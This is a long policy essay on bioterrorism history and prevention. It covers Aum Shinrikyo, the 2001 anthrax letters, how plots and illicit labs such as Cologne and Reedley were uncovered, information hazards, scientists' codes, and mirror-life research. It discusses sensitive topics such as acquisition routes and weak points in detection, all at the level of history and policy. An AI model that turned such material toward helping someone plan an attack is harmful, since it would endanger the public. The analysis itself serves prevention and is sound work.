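Aum Shinrikyo was a religious group that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalypse was coming, and after a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 elections he decided to hasten it. Most of what outsiders know about the group's biological work comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. The study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) used these interviews to reconstruct that work. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, describes its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

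Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. These attacks apparently harmed nobody, and the authorities did not recognize them as attacks. The group then turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

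Bleek thinks the most likely reason for the biological failures is that Aum never had a harmful strain of either microbe. He also thinks that if the group had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. One obstacle was a lack of relevant experience. Aum's chief biologist had trained as a virologist, but the weapons he was trying to make depended on bacteria. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the study's launch, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." By contrast, he thinks someone with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe.

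Aum was also badly run, and its money did not make up for that. CNAS reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, and the group began large-scale production without establishing that it had anything dangerous to produce. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* describes fantastical thinking and capricious leadership in the group's other weapons projects.

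Scientists normally obtain microbes from culture collections, which keep and distribute reference strains. These collections may have unintentionally hindered Aum. Bleek says that the group chose not to approach legitimate collections, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace an order after an attack. Danzig's team suspects that Aum instead got its anthrax, a strain used in vaccines, from a contact at the chief biologist's old university. If so, fear of leaving a record led the group to a worse source. However, Aum may also have obtained some material from a collection in South America, which would be another case of an attacker looking for the least protected supplier.

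Bleek finds that moral norms appear to have played little role in the group's move from killing individuals to attempting mass murder. The group escalated gradually. Members concealed an accidental death in 1988, then murdered a follower who wanted to leave, then murdered a lawyer and his family. Each crime made the next one easier and made it riskier for anyone involved to go to the police.

### Why nobody stopped Aum earlier

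Many people were suspicious of Aum. Families of members protested when it applied for legal recognition as a religion, but the Tokyo government granted it in August 1989. Recognition brought legal protections that made officials reluctant to intrude. Tsutsumi Sakamoto, the lawyer Aum murdered, disappeared with his wife and infant son that November. Police found an Aum badge in his home but did not think they had enough evidence for an arrest, according to *Timeline of Events in the "Aum Affair"*.

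More warnings followed in 1993, when Aum's neighbors complained about a foul smell and residue from one of its buildings. Police visited and took samples, but Bleek reports that nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. In September 1994, after the sarin attack in Matsumoto, a lawyers' group took its information about Aum to the police in Kanagawa, according to Hirata (2001), a lawyer who campaigned against Aum.

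The Los Angeles Times (2001) found that complaints about Aum from neighbors, parents, former members and journalists had not led to a prosecution. Once the authorities put thousands of officers on the case, evidence that had been available all along, including suspicious chemical purchases by front companies, quickly led them to the group. Until then, Japan's police, military and security agencies had protected their own jurisdictions and had not pooled their resources. The public's warnings therefore achieved little, because no institution combined them and acted on them.

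When the police did act, even for other reasons, they seriously disrupted Aum's weapons programs. In autumn 1990, they arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase, not knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Its biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. CNAS reports that the Danzig study called police pursuit of the group "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action made Aum shelve its weapons programs several times.

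This is some of the best historical evidence that ordinary law enforcement can disrupt a weapons program, although the biological work might have failed anyway, and the group later resumed it. Pressure can also provoke an attack. In March 1995, Aum released sarin on the subway after its leaders learned that the police were planning raids. Bleek concludes that authorities should respond firmly to a group's early and lesser crimes, before it has much to defend.

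### The anthrax letters and the case against an insider

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organizations. At least 22 people fell ill, and five of them died. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, mailed the letters and acted alone.

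The department's case rests partly on Ivins's access to the spores. Genetic analysis led the FBI to a flask of spores he had created and looked after, and investigators ruled out everyone else who could have used it. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give a convincing reason. The department also argues that he had a motive, because the vaccine program he had worked on for more than 20 years was failing before the attacks and recovered after them. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested this evidence.

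The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science. The Council agreed that the letters contained the strain the FBI had identified, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask being the original source, but some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility that investigators had not rigorously explored. The Council took no view on anyone's guilt and did not review the rest of the criminal case, so its doubts weaken the scientific evidence but do not refute the case as a whole.

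It also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time the attack required. This complicates the department's argument, since investigators had excluded other people partly because they thought those people lacked the ability or opportunity. The letters therefore provide little evidence of how rare the necessary skill is.

### What vetting would have had to notice

If the department is right, only the attacker's employer, his colleagues or the people who vetted him could have stopped him in advance. In 2009, a federal judge authorized a panel of mostly psychiatrists to examine Ivins's records for lessons. Lawfare reports that the panel concluded his long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance and from working with dangerous pathogens.

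Officials could have found much of Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off his medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist he had seen before the laboratory hired him in 1980. Background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records, according to CBS News' *Panel*. On other forms, he put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked what he meant. NTI's *Risky Business*, which reports a talk by Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, adds that Ivins's therapists sent letters that went unread because of their "length and illegibility".

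Colleagues had warnings as well. Ivins wrote to one about his growing paranoia, and nobody reported it. Suspicions help only if colleagues voice them and somebody listens. Ivins was also good at keeping the parts of his life separate. Schouten said the panel was "very impressed with his capacity to 'wall-off'" (Washington Times, 2011).

The panel's findings depend heavily on hindsight. Its members already knew whom to look for, and they had Ivins's sealed medical records, which a court released after his death. Its chairman had also consulted for the FBI during the investigation. The panel did not try to derive a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believes that one exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Vetting can follow up a specific warning, but it cannot use a list of traits to identify a future attacker. The panel recommended that clearance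 applicants be required to consent to the release of their medical records. That might have exposed Ivins's history, but it could also worsen the problem by discouraging scientists from seeking treatment.

Besides a warning that nobody passed on, the investigation involved many sincere tips about an innocent man. Early on, numerous people told the FBI that they suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick researcher, and by August 2002 the FBI's interest in him was public. Investigators later cleared him completely because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. Any system that encourages people to report their colleagues needs a quick and discreet way to clear those who are wrongly suspected.

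Biologists and officials disagreed about how much to change. Congress and federal agencies had tightened the rules on select agents after the anthrax letters. Within a year of the FBI's identification of Ivins, two expert panels, one of them from the National Research Council, judged the existing checks on scientists sufficient. Culp (2013) accuses microbiologists, agencies and regulators of wishful thinking and cosmetic changes. The panels were reasonably concerned about burdening thousands of honest scientists because of one case, but the checks they defended were meant for people like Ivins, and a later review of his records found that investigators had not followed up clues they already had.

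### Whether skill and organization are the main barriers

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, argues that policymakers worry too much about materials and published information, and that the main barriers are tacit knowledge and organization. She compares the American and Soviet programs with smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa and with Aum Shinrikyo, and finds that money and equipment did not reliably produce weapons.

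Her explanation is that the knowledge needed for such work is held largely by people and teams. Scientists build it up through practice and pass it on by working together, so a program loses some of it when a team breaks up. Good managers keep teams stable and encourage them to share problems. Secrecy undermines this by dividing staff into groups that cannot talk to one another and making it risky to hire experts or ask outsiders for advice.

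If she is right, societal measures can work even when they fail to prevent a program. A treaty that drives weapons work into secrecy, or a police force that frightens a group into dismantling its facilities, makes the work slower and less efficient. Paying former weapons scientists to do civilian work keeps their experience away from other buyers. Aum fits the theory well, but the Soviet program suggests that a rich state can sustain secret work for a long time despite the inefficiency. The theory also gives no reason to worry less about insiders, who already have the skill and work inside a functioning organization.

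History can support such a theory, but it offers too few cases to test it well. Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. Al-Qaeda was also interested in biological weapons but never carried out such an attack. Of the two attempts, only the anthrax letters killed people. Even if the two were comparable, one success in two attempts would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%.

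The known cases are also a biased sample, because historians rarely hear about programs that stayed secret or that their planners quietly abandoned. Even well-documented cases can be interpreted in more than one way. Aum's failure could mean that biological weapons are very hard to make, or that Aum was unusually incompetent. Bleek thinks both are partly true and warns that a future group may be more competent.

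AI and commercial services could weaken both of the barriers Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Chatbots now offer troubleshooting advice that used to require an experienced colleague. Contract laboratories and automated "cloud labs" sell practical work that a group once had to learn to do itself. Some of what scholars call tacit knowledge may be knowledge that nobody had written down yet. The laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage is some evidence for her view, though models have improved since then.

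AI's effect on how people organize may be just as important. If AI lets one person do the work of several, that person no longer has to recruit specialists or manage a team in secret, and fewer people might defect, quarrel or go to the police. Defectors exposed the Soviet program, and people who had fled Aum were among the first to warn about the group. Smaller groups would therefore remove one of the main ways outsiders have learned of such work. Suppliers, landlords and neighbors would then become more important, because even someone working alone has to buy materials and needs somewhere to use them.

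## How plots and illicit laboratories came to light, and what publicity does

How earlier plots came to light is the best guide to whether suppliers, landlords and neighbors can prevent an attack. Researchers have collected hundreds of cases, but few were serious, and researchers usually learned more about the weapon than about who first noticed something wrong.

### What the collections count

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to list every publicly reported case since 1900 in which a terrorist, criminal or covert state agent used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. By the 2001 revision, he had researched 269 alleged cases and confirmed 180 of them.

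| Confirmed cases, 1900–2000 | Terrorists | Criminals | Others or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used it or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

Threats and hoaxes make up three-quarters of the total. In a century of cases, Carus could confirm only 33 in which somebody had an agent, and only one terrorist group that had made anyone ill. He also found that almost everyone who claimed to have an agent was lying, and that people who did have one almost never announced it, so police can't wait for a threat.

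*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a newer collection at START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. It covers 593 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events between 1990 and 2024, nearly all of them ideologically motivated. About 22% of the events involved a biological agent, but only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks did. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which can poison people but does not spread between them.

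The best-known terrorism collection, START's *Global Terrorism Database*, is less useful here. It has more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020. START's list of the details it records for each incident includes the date, place, weapon, target, casualties and perpetrators, but not how the incident came to light.

All these collections rely on public sources. More than a third of the individuals in START's companion database of perpetrators operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the relative openness of American courts. Governments also keep some cases secret, and these may include some of the most serious. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) quotes Jeff Alstott, a former White House official, who told the Senate in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with non-state actors seeking to use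 biological weapons on a strategic scale.

### Chance, tips and surveillance

Failed plots tell us more about discovery than successful attacks do, and START has recorded slightly more of them, with 308 failed or abandoned CBRN plots and 283 attacks. In a 2024 conference talk, Binder examined how the failed plots came to light. A high proportion were discovered through chance encounters with the police, and relatively few through informants, undercover agents or sting operations, according to START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*.

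Chance may have exposed fewer plots than these records suggest. Binder thinks the records significantly understate the role of surveillance, especially electronic surveillance by the US government, because many searches that police attributed to "probable cause" probably began with a surveillance tip-off. In addition, most of the plots were chemical, and biological plots may be discovered in different ways.

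In larger studies of ordinary terrorism, the public played a greater part in uncovering plots. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009, including those that ended in an attack. More than 80% of the foiled plots came to light through initial clues from law enforcement or the public. Tips from the public and informants thwarted about 40%, and in nearly one in five, police recognized a terrorist plot while investigating a seemingly ordinary crime. Because the 40% includes tips from informants, the share due to ordinary citizens alone is smaller.

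Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reaches a similar conclusion from 176 thwarted or failed plots against American targets over 25 years. He argues that most plots fail because of conventional police work rather than imaginative analysis, and he rejects the common view that intelligence fails because agencies cannot "connect the dots". His argument challenges RAND's proposal for a shared warning system. But most of the plots he studied were not biological, and a bomb plot often requires contact with people or goods that police already watch. Someone who buys legal laboratory supplies may never meet an undercover officer, so combining weak signals could matter more for biological plots than it did in his cases.

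Many lone plotters talk, a weakness that requires no technology to exploit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) collects studies of this "leakage" among lone attackers of all kinds. One found that 26% revealed specific intentions, another that 21% shared some details of the attack, and a third that 76% leaked something. The lower figures are more relevant, since a vague remark about revenge gives a listener little to report.

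Suppose a quarter of lone plotters reveal a specific plan, half of the people who hear it report it, and the police act effectively on half of those reports. Tips would then stop about 6% of plots. If everyone who heard a plan reported it, that share would double, and it would double again if the police acted effectively on every report. Awareness campaigns address only reporting, and even with both improvements, tips would not stop the three-quarters of plotters who reveal no specific plan.

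There is usually time for somebody to notice. Another study that Righetti cites found that lone attackers in the United States averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. A relative or a landlord might have become suspicious of the lone attackers during those five years, but nobody stopped them in that time.

### An attack that passed for bad hygiene

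The one terrorist attack in Carus's collection known to have made people ill shows how badly efforts to uncover an attack can go. In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with *Salmonella* to keep local people from voting in an election. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to the hospital, but nobody died.

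Health officials noticed the outbreak at once and investigated it intensively, but did not discover its cause. In a report, a state official blamed unsanitary restaurant workers and dismissed deliberate contamination. Credible evidence of an attack emerged about a year later, when the cult fell apart and former members began talking to the police. Insiders also exposed the Soviet program, which outsiders had missed.

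Fear of discovery may still have limited the damage. Carus reports that the group considered the bacterium that causes typhoid fever but rejected it, mainly because an outbreak would attract too much attention. The cult was right that officials would react differently to an unusual disease. An alert health service can therefore influence an attacker's choice of agent even when it fails to recognize the attack. However, this is a single case, and the group wanted to incapacitate voters rather than kill them.

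### The Cologne ricin plot

In June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man, Sief Allah H., at an apartment building in Cologne, where they found more than 3,000 castor beans and a small quantity of ricin, the poison the beans contain. According to a detailed account published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, the authorities came to suspect him after several people each noticed something different.

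City officials raised the first concern in December 2017, when they told the police that he had reported his Tunisian passport lost, which can be a sign that someone wants to hide travel to a conflict zone. Domestic intelligence later learned that he had twice tried to reach Syria that autumn and that Turkey had stopped him both times. In January 2018 his wife reported him for domestic violence, and police ordered him out of the apartment for at least ten days. She soon withdrew the complaint. A member of the public also told domestic intelligence that he was probably a radical who sympathized with the Islamic State.

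German authorities learned about the poison only from a foreign intelligence service, which had spotted his online purchases of castor beans through electronic surveillance. The Combating Terrorism Center says the service was British, while the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, says it was American. German agencies then tapped his phone, watched him around the clock and arrested him within weeks. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison (DW, *10 years for IS ricin attack plan*, 2020).

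The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that police could prevent a possible attack only because intelligence services had flagged the purchases. That is probably correct, although the account relies partly on interviews with security officials, who have an interest in showing that surveillance works. The earlier reports could not have revealed the plot, since they came before the known orders, which the buyer placed in May, but they made the purchases easier to interpret. Castor beans are legal to buy, and a large order from a man with no record might have seemed meant for gardening. The earlier reports and the purchases had to be considered together, which agencies could do at a German center where police and intelligence services share information.

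He bought the beans through a large online marketplace, and the account mentions no report from any merchant. Each merchant saw an order for a lawful product and had no way of knowing about the passport, the tip or the trips to Turkey. The origin of about a thousand of the beans remained unknown, so even the surveillance had apparently missed some of what he acquired.

German prosecutors alleged that he was also in touch on the messaging app Telegram with at least two people linked to the Islamic State, one of whom advised him on making ricin. Each contact was another person who could be caught or reveal the plot. A plotter who asks a downloaded AI model instead sends no messages for anyone to intercept.

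### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, the only full-time code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, went to a warehouse after a complaint about vehicles parked in its loading dock. She noticed a foul smell and a garden hose running into the building, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The hose clearly violated the building code, which gave her a reason to go in.

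Inside the laboratory in Reedley, California, workers in gloves and masks were packing pregnancy tests. The laboratory also held dozens of refrigerators and freezers, about 1,000 white mice, and thousands of vials of biological substances. Some vials were labeled in Mandarin, others in a code that nobody ever deciphered, and others with the names of pathogens in English, according to *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

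Harper found the laboratory partly by luck, since nobody had suspected it was there. Righetti cites the case as evidence that the authorities have limited oversight of private laboratories. But the discovery also depended on the city employing someone to follow up complaints about parking, who was observant and had the authority to enter. Such jobs appear in no biosecurity budget, but cities that cut them would lose a protection against illicit laboratories.

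Getting other agencies to act was harder. Harper says that the city and the county health department asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, to sample and identify the contents of the unlabeled vials, and that the CDC refused. The office of Congressman Jim Costa, who represents the area, has published her account. It also relays the committee's finding that the CDC failed to locate a refrigerator marked "Ebola", which left local officials to handle its destruction. Without tests, nobody can say what many of the vials contained. The published accounts describe an illegal business with dangerous material but do not establish that anyone there was planning an attack.

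Most people learned of the laboratory in July 2023, seven months after Harper's visit, when the MidValley Times, a local newspaper, reported on it. According to The Business Journal, a congressional subpoena to the city followed, and then an investigation. A court later found the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, guilty on all 12 counts connected with the laboratory.

The Reedley and Cologne cases suggest that the first person to notice something does not need to recognize a biological weapon. A parking complaint and a lost passport were enough to start a file. It matters more that the next office knows what to do with the file, and Germany's agencies handled this much better than America's. Strom and colleagues found similar problems when they interviewed American police and intelligence officials. The agencies had no uniform format for reports of suspicious activity and no systematic way to review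 them. Staff passed reports upward at the slightest suspicion and rarely learned what came of them. A public campaign that doubled the number of tips would make these problems worse unless the agencies also hired people to check the tips.

### When warnings give people ideas

Publicity can also increase the danger. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only after its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. US forces later found the beginnings of an anthrax program in Afghanistan.

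This is unusually direct evidence of an information hazard, because the attacker himself names the cause. But it is still one man's explanation, and there were other ways to hear of such weapons, such as the worldwide news coverage of the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway four years earlier. His interest did not lead to an attack.

Different kinds of information hazard call for different precautions. Technical details help someone who already wants to act. An idea can suggest a weapon to someone who had not considered it. Attention can do harm without adding any new fact, by persuading people that a known weapon is especially feared or easy to make. The memo concerns attention, while the Cologne plot involved technical details. Sief Allah H. most likely followed a video manual that a jihadist group had put online in 2016. Two brothers whom French police had arrested in Paris a month earlier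 allegedly had the same manual. Removing such a manual would deprive attackers of specific instructions, but keeping quiet about the existence of ricin would achieve very little.

Hoaxes are a second harm of publicity. A letter claiming to contain anthrax frightens only people who have heard of anthrax, so a hoaxer relies on earlier publicity. Of Carus's 180 confirmed cases, 153 date from the 1990s, when officials and journalists began to discuss bioterrorism widely, and most of these were threats or hoaxes. Another wave of hoaxes followed the anthrax letters of 2001. The timing fits the idea that publicity encourages imitation, but does not prove it. Recent cases are easier to find in newspaper archives, and Carus revised his view of the trend as he found more cases. Nobody could separate the effect of news coverage on the hoaxes after the 2001 letters from the effect of the five deaths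 those letters caused.

Even an empty threat uses resources, because responders must treat a suspicious powder as dangerous until a laboratory has tested it. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore a real one.

Warnings about AI can convey the same message that al-Qaeda picked up. CNAS quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, telling Congress in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large biological attack. A year later, CNAS judged that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. Amodei was making a forecast that lawmakers needed to hear, but someone looking for a weapon could conclude from such statements that the difficult part is over.

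The remedy is to publicize the difficulties as well as the danger. Binder finds that the non-state actors in his data generally lack significant chemical or biological skill, and he identifies 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned. An accurate account of how often people fail could discourage others. It might also lead them to plot with conventional weapons instead, as happened after at least 12 of those 32 abandoned plots. That may be better for society as a whole, because a bomb cannot start an epidemic, but it would still harm the people near it.

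### What silence costs

Those who favor publicity reply that people cannot guard against a danger that nobody has described to them. The Oregon attack supports this view. Carus notes that the first official account appeared in 1997, 13 years after the attack, a delay he considers unsurprising given the little interest in the subject. Until then, a health department facing a similar outbreak had no official account to learn from. Carus also argues that a habit of denying the danger led US intelligence to overlook Aum Shinrikyo, even though the cult was openly hostile to the United States.

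Suppliers, officials and voters need different information. A supplier needs to know which combinations of orders are suspicious and whom to call. A building inspector needs to know how to recognize a hazard, leave safely and get a quick answer from a health agency. Voters need enough information to judge whether to pay for these precautions. None of them needs a method for making a weapon. Warning signs are the hardest information to handle, because publishing them also helps plotters hide them. Agencies can give the full list to suppliers and inspectors and publish only a general description with a telephone number.

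Scientists are a special case because they already have the technical knowledge, and training can concentrate on what they should do with it.

### From concern to action

General concern about AI or bioterrorism, as measured by opinion polls, is a weak guide to whether people would recognize and report a plot or an illicit laboratory. Someone may be terrified of AI-made pathogens and still not know what an unlicensed laboratory looks like or where to report one. A better measure would be whether people report the right things and whether anyone responds.

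Publicity about Reedley led to a subpoena, a congressional report and a bill, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act. Costa has also worked on legislation to train code enforcement officers to identify highly infectious diseases, according to his office. Harper, who acted the same day she found the laboratory, has been telling her counterparts elsewhere how to respond faster and more safely than she could. But when the court convicted Zhu, after more than two and a half years of publicity, the federal law that let the laboratory operate unnoticed had not changed, and Costa's office was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

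## Whether training, codes and peer pressure change scientists' conduct

Training and codes of conduct are meant to influence what life scientists do with their skills and whether they notice when a colleague misuses theirs. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of what scientists know and what they say they would support or have done, and hardly any of it comes from observing their conduct.

### What scientists know about misuse

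In the mid-2000s, Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter began running seminars for working researchers. The seminars were meant to inform researchers about dual-use research and get them to discuss the policies under debate, according to the University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research*. IDSA, an Indian defense research institute, credits the seminars with starting a wave of similar efforts (IDSA, 2024).

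Dando summarized the results in a biography for the World Federation for Culture Collections. More than 2,500 people in 13 countries had taken part in the seminars, and with few exceptions the practicing scientists had hardly thought about dual use or their own ethical responsibilities. People who attend a seminar are not a random sample, and Dando was describing his own project. But he found much the same in every country, so poor teaching in one place cannot explain it.

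Awareness also depends on the field. In interviews and discussions with Swiss scientists, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* found that people who worked with dangerous infectious agents already considered security when they designed experiments. In other fields, participants thought awareness was low even among biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said their courses had left out misuse, including those that covered biosafety and scientific integrity. This matters because dual-use research can also come from work without a pathogen, such as studies of the immune system or computer models of viruses, and the scientists doing it may never have had a reason to think about weapons.

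### What scientists say they have done

In 2007, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed AAAS members in the life sciences. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), some respondents said they had ended collaborations, dropped projects or kept results to themselves because they were worried about misuse, although no rule required it. The committee behind the report had expected fewer respondents to report such changes.

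If these respondents answered accurately, professional norms can change conduct without enforcement. But the response rate was low, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Some of the changes also may not have made anyone safer. A few respondents described foreigners as potential security risks, and the committee worried that some scientists were excluding foreign colleagues for that reason.

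Most respondents wanted professional societies to adopt a code of conduct, while only a minority supported more federal oversight. Their support for a code doesn't show that they would follow one. They may have favored it partly because it would require less of them than a law.

A newer survey, *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025), measured scientists' sense of responsibility separately from their habits. Its participants were researchers at one prestigious US university who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They reported how often a typical scientist in the field should consider a given risk, and how often they considered it themselves. A different group of participants answered about each risk.

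| | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse | Release of dangerous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Had formal training focused on it | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 7 of 25 | 2 of 31 | 8 of 28 |

Nearly all participants thought a typical scientist should consider deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information at least once a year. Yet the most common answer among students, postdocs and staff was that they had never, or almost never, done so for their own laboratory.

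These researchers already accepted that misuse was their concern, but they lacked training and a regular occasion to think about it, so making it a standing item at laboratory meetings would probably achieve more than another appeal to their conscience.

The sample was small, with 127 usable responses from 347 people contacted, and most participants worked in laboratories with fairly low-risk organisms. Greene and colleagues suspect that the people who did not reply were even less engaged. The survey also relied on participants' own reports, and someone who considers a risk may still do nothing about it.

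### Why good intentions do not become habits

Most participants in the same survey thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering these risks, and only seven thought they encouraged it. A postdoc who drops a risky project loses a publication and gets no credit for the decision.

Participants also found dangerous information more of a burden late in a project. On a five-point scale, they rated the burden of dealing with it at 2.4 during design and 3.3 during writing and publication, when a scientist may already have spent years on the results. These ratings fit the 2007 survey, in which many of the precautions came before publication, and suggest that checks work best before an experiment begins. Greene and colleagues recommend a short checklist for every project, such as the "Dual-Use Quickscan" from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, so that most work passes quickly and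 only a few projects need a closer look.

Journals could catch some of what earlier checks miss, but few had prepared to do so when David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed them more than a decade ago. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that they contacted 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and that only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such manuscripts without ever having heard the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Journals are still free to choose whether to have a policy. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* only advised them to consider special review procedures.

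### Codes, a student competition and the FBI

Scientific organizations have written many codes of conduct since the early 2000s. IDSA lists examples from the American Society for Microbiology, the Dutch academy of sciences and the amateur biology movement. The best-known international text is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and a global network of science academies developed together. Its ten principles cover topics such as training, research management and publication, and are meant as a basis for institutions to write their own codes.

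The guidelines gave Chinese and American scientists a common text, which is useful when their governments distrust each other. It is unknown whether the guidelines changed anyone's conduct. Greene's team collected its answers only about six months after they appeared, which was too early to test their effect. Nobody seems to have compared laboratories before and after they adopted a code.

The student competition iGEM has more influence over its participants, because it can disqualify teams that break its rules. Each year, hundreds of teams engineer organisms or biological parts and present the results. Teams have to describe the risks of their projects, ask permission for certain organisms and procedures, and keep engineered organisms inside the laboratory. The organizers can therefore see whether students comply during the project, which a survey cannot show. It is unclear whether students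 keep these habits after joining a laboratory that doesn't require them. Students who choose iGEM may also already be unusually conscientious.

Amateur biologists, who work at home or in shared community laboratories, often have neither an employer nor a biosafety officer. The FBI's early dealings with them went badly. In 2004, it investigated the American artist Steve Kurtz for bioterrorism after police saw laboratory equipment in his home. He used the equipment for art projects with harmless bacteria, and a judge later dismissed the remaining charges, which were for fraud. The FBI then tried a friendlier approach, sending agents to amateur biologists' meetings and iGEM events to explain the bureau's concerns and give people someone to call.

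That contact is the most valuable part of the program. An amateur who has met an agent is more likely to report a suspicious newcomer, and an agent who has visited a community laboratory is less likely to mistake it for a weapons factory. But these benefits are plausible rather than proven, because the FBI has published little about how many reports it received or what came of them. The program also depends on trust built over years, which a single heavy-handed investigation could destroy.

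Researchers could better test biosecurity training with a randomized trial, like one Greene and colleagues cite on ethics discussions inside working laboratories. Members of the laboratories that held the discussions later reported better conversations about research ethics. That trial dealt with authorship and data management and relied on self-reports. A trial of biosecurity training could also measure conduct, for example by checking whether participants report a staged irregularity.

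### How scientists turned against mirror life

The clearest recent example of scientists changing course concerns hypothetical "mirror organisms". Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. For example, DNA is built from right-handed components and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms.

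Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations. A mirror bacterium might therefore evade all of them, cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it.

In 1992, a group writing in the journal *Science* warned that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life and asked their makers to consider this before starting, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The warning did not establish a norm. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded a multimillion-dollar grant for work that aimed to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related research.

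The next attempt began with a few private conversations. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had started to study the risk with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and he began calling experts in the relevant fields he knew less well. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes how Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and co-author of the survey above, at a restaurant near Washington in February 2022. Esvelt hoped to hear that he had missed something, but Relman could not reassure him.

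In December 2024, 38 researchers from 10 countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report by many of the same people. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would be safe. Several of them were giving up their own hopes of helping to create mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, and notes that recipients of the 2019 grant helped write the report.

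### What changed after the warning

Funders responded first. Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of research, said it would not support efforts to create mirror organisms. Ireland reports that several other US funders took similar positions, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In July 2026 the U.S. Government included creating mirror organisms among the research it will not fund.

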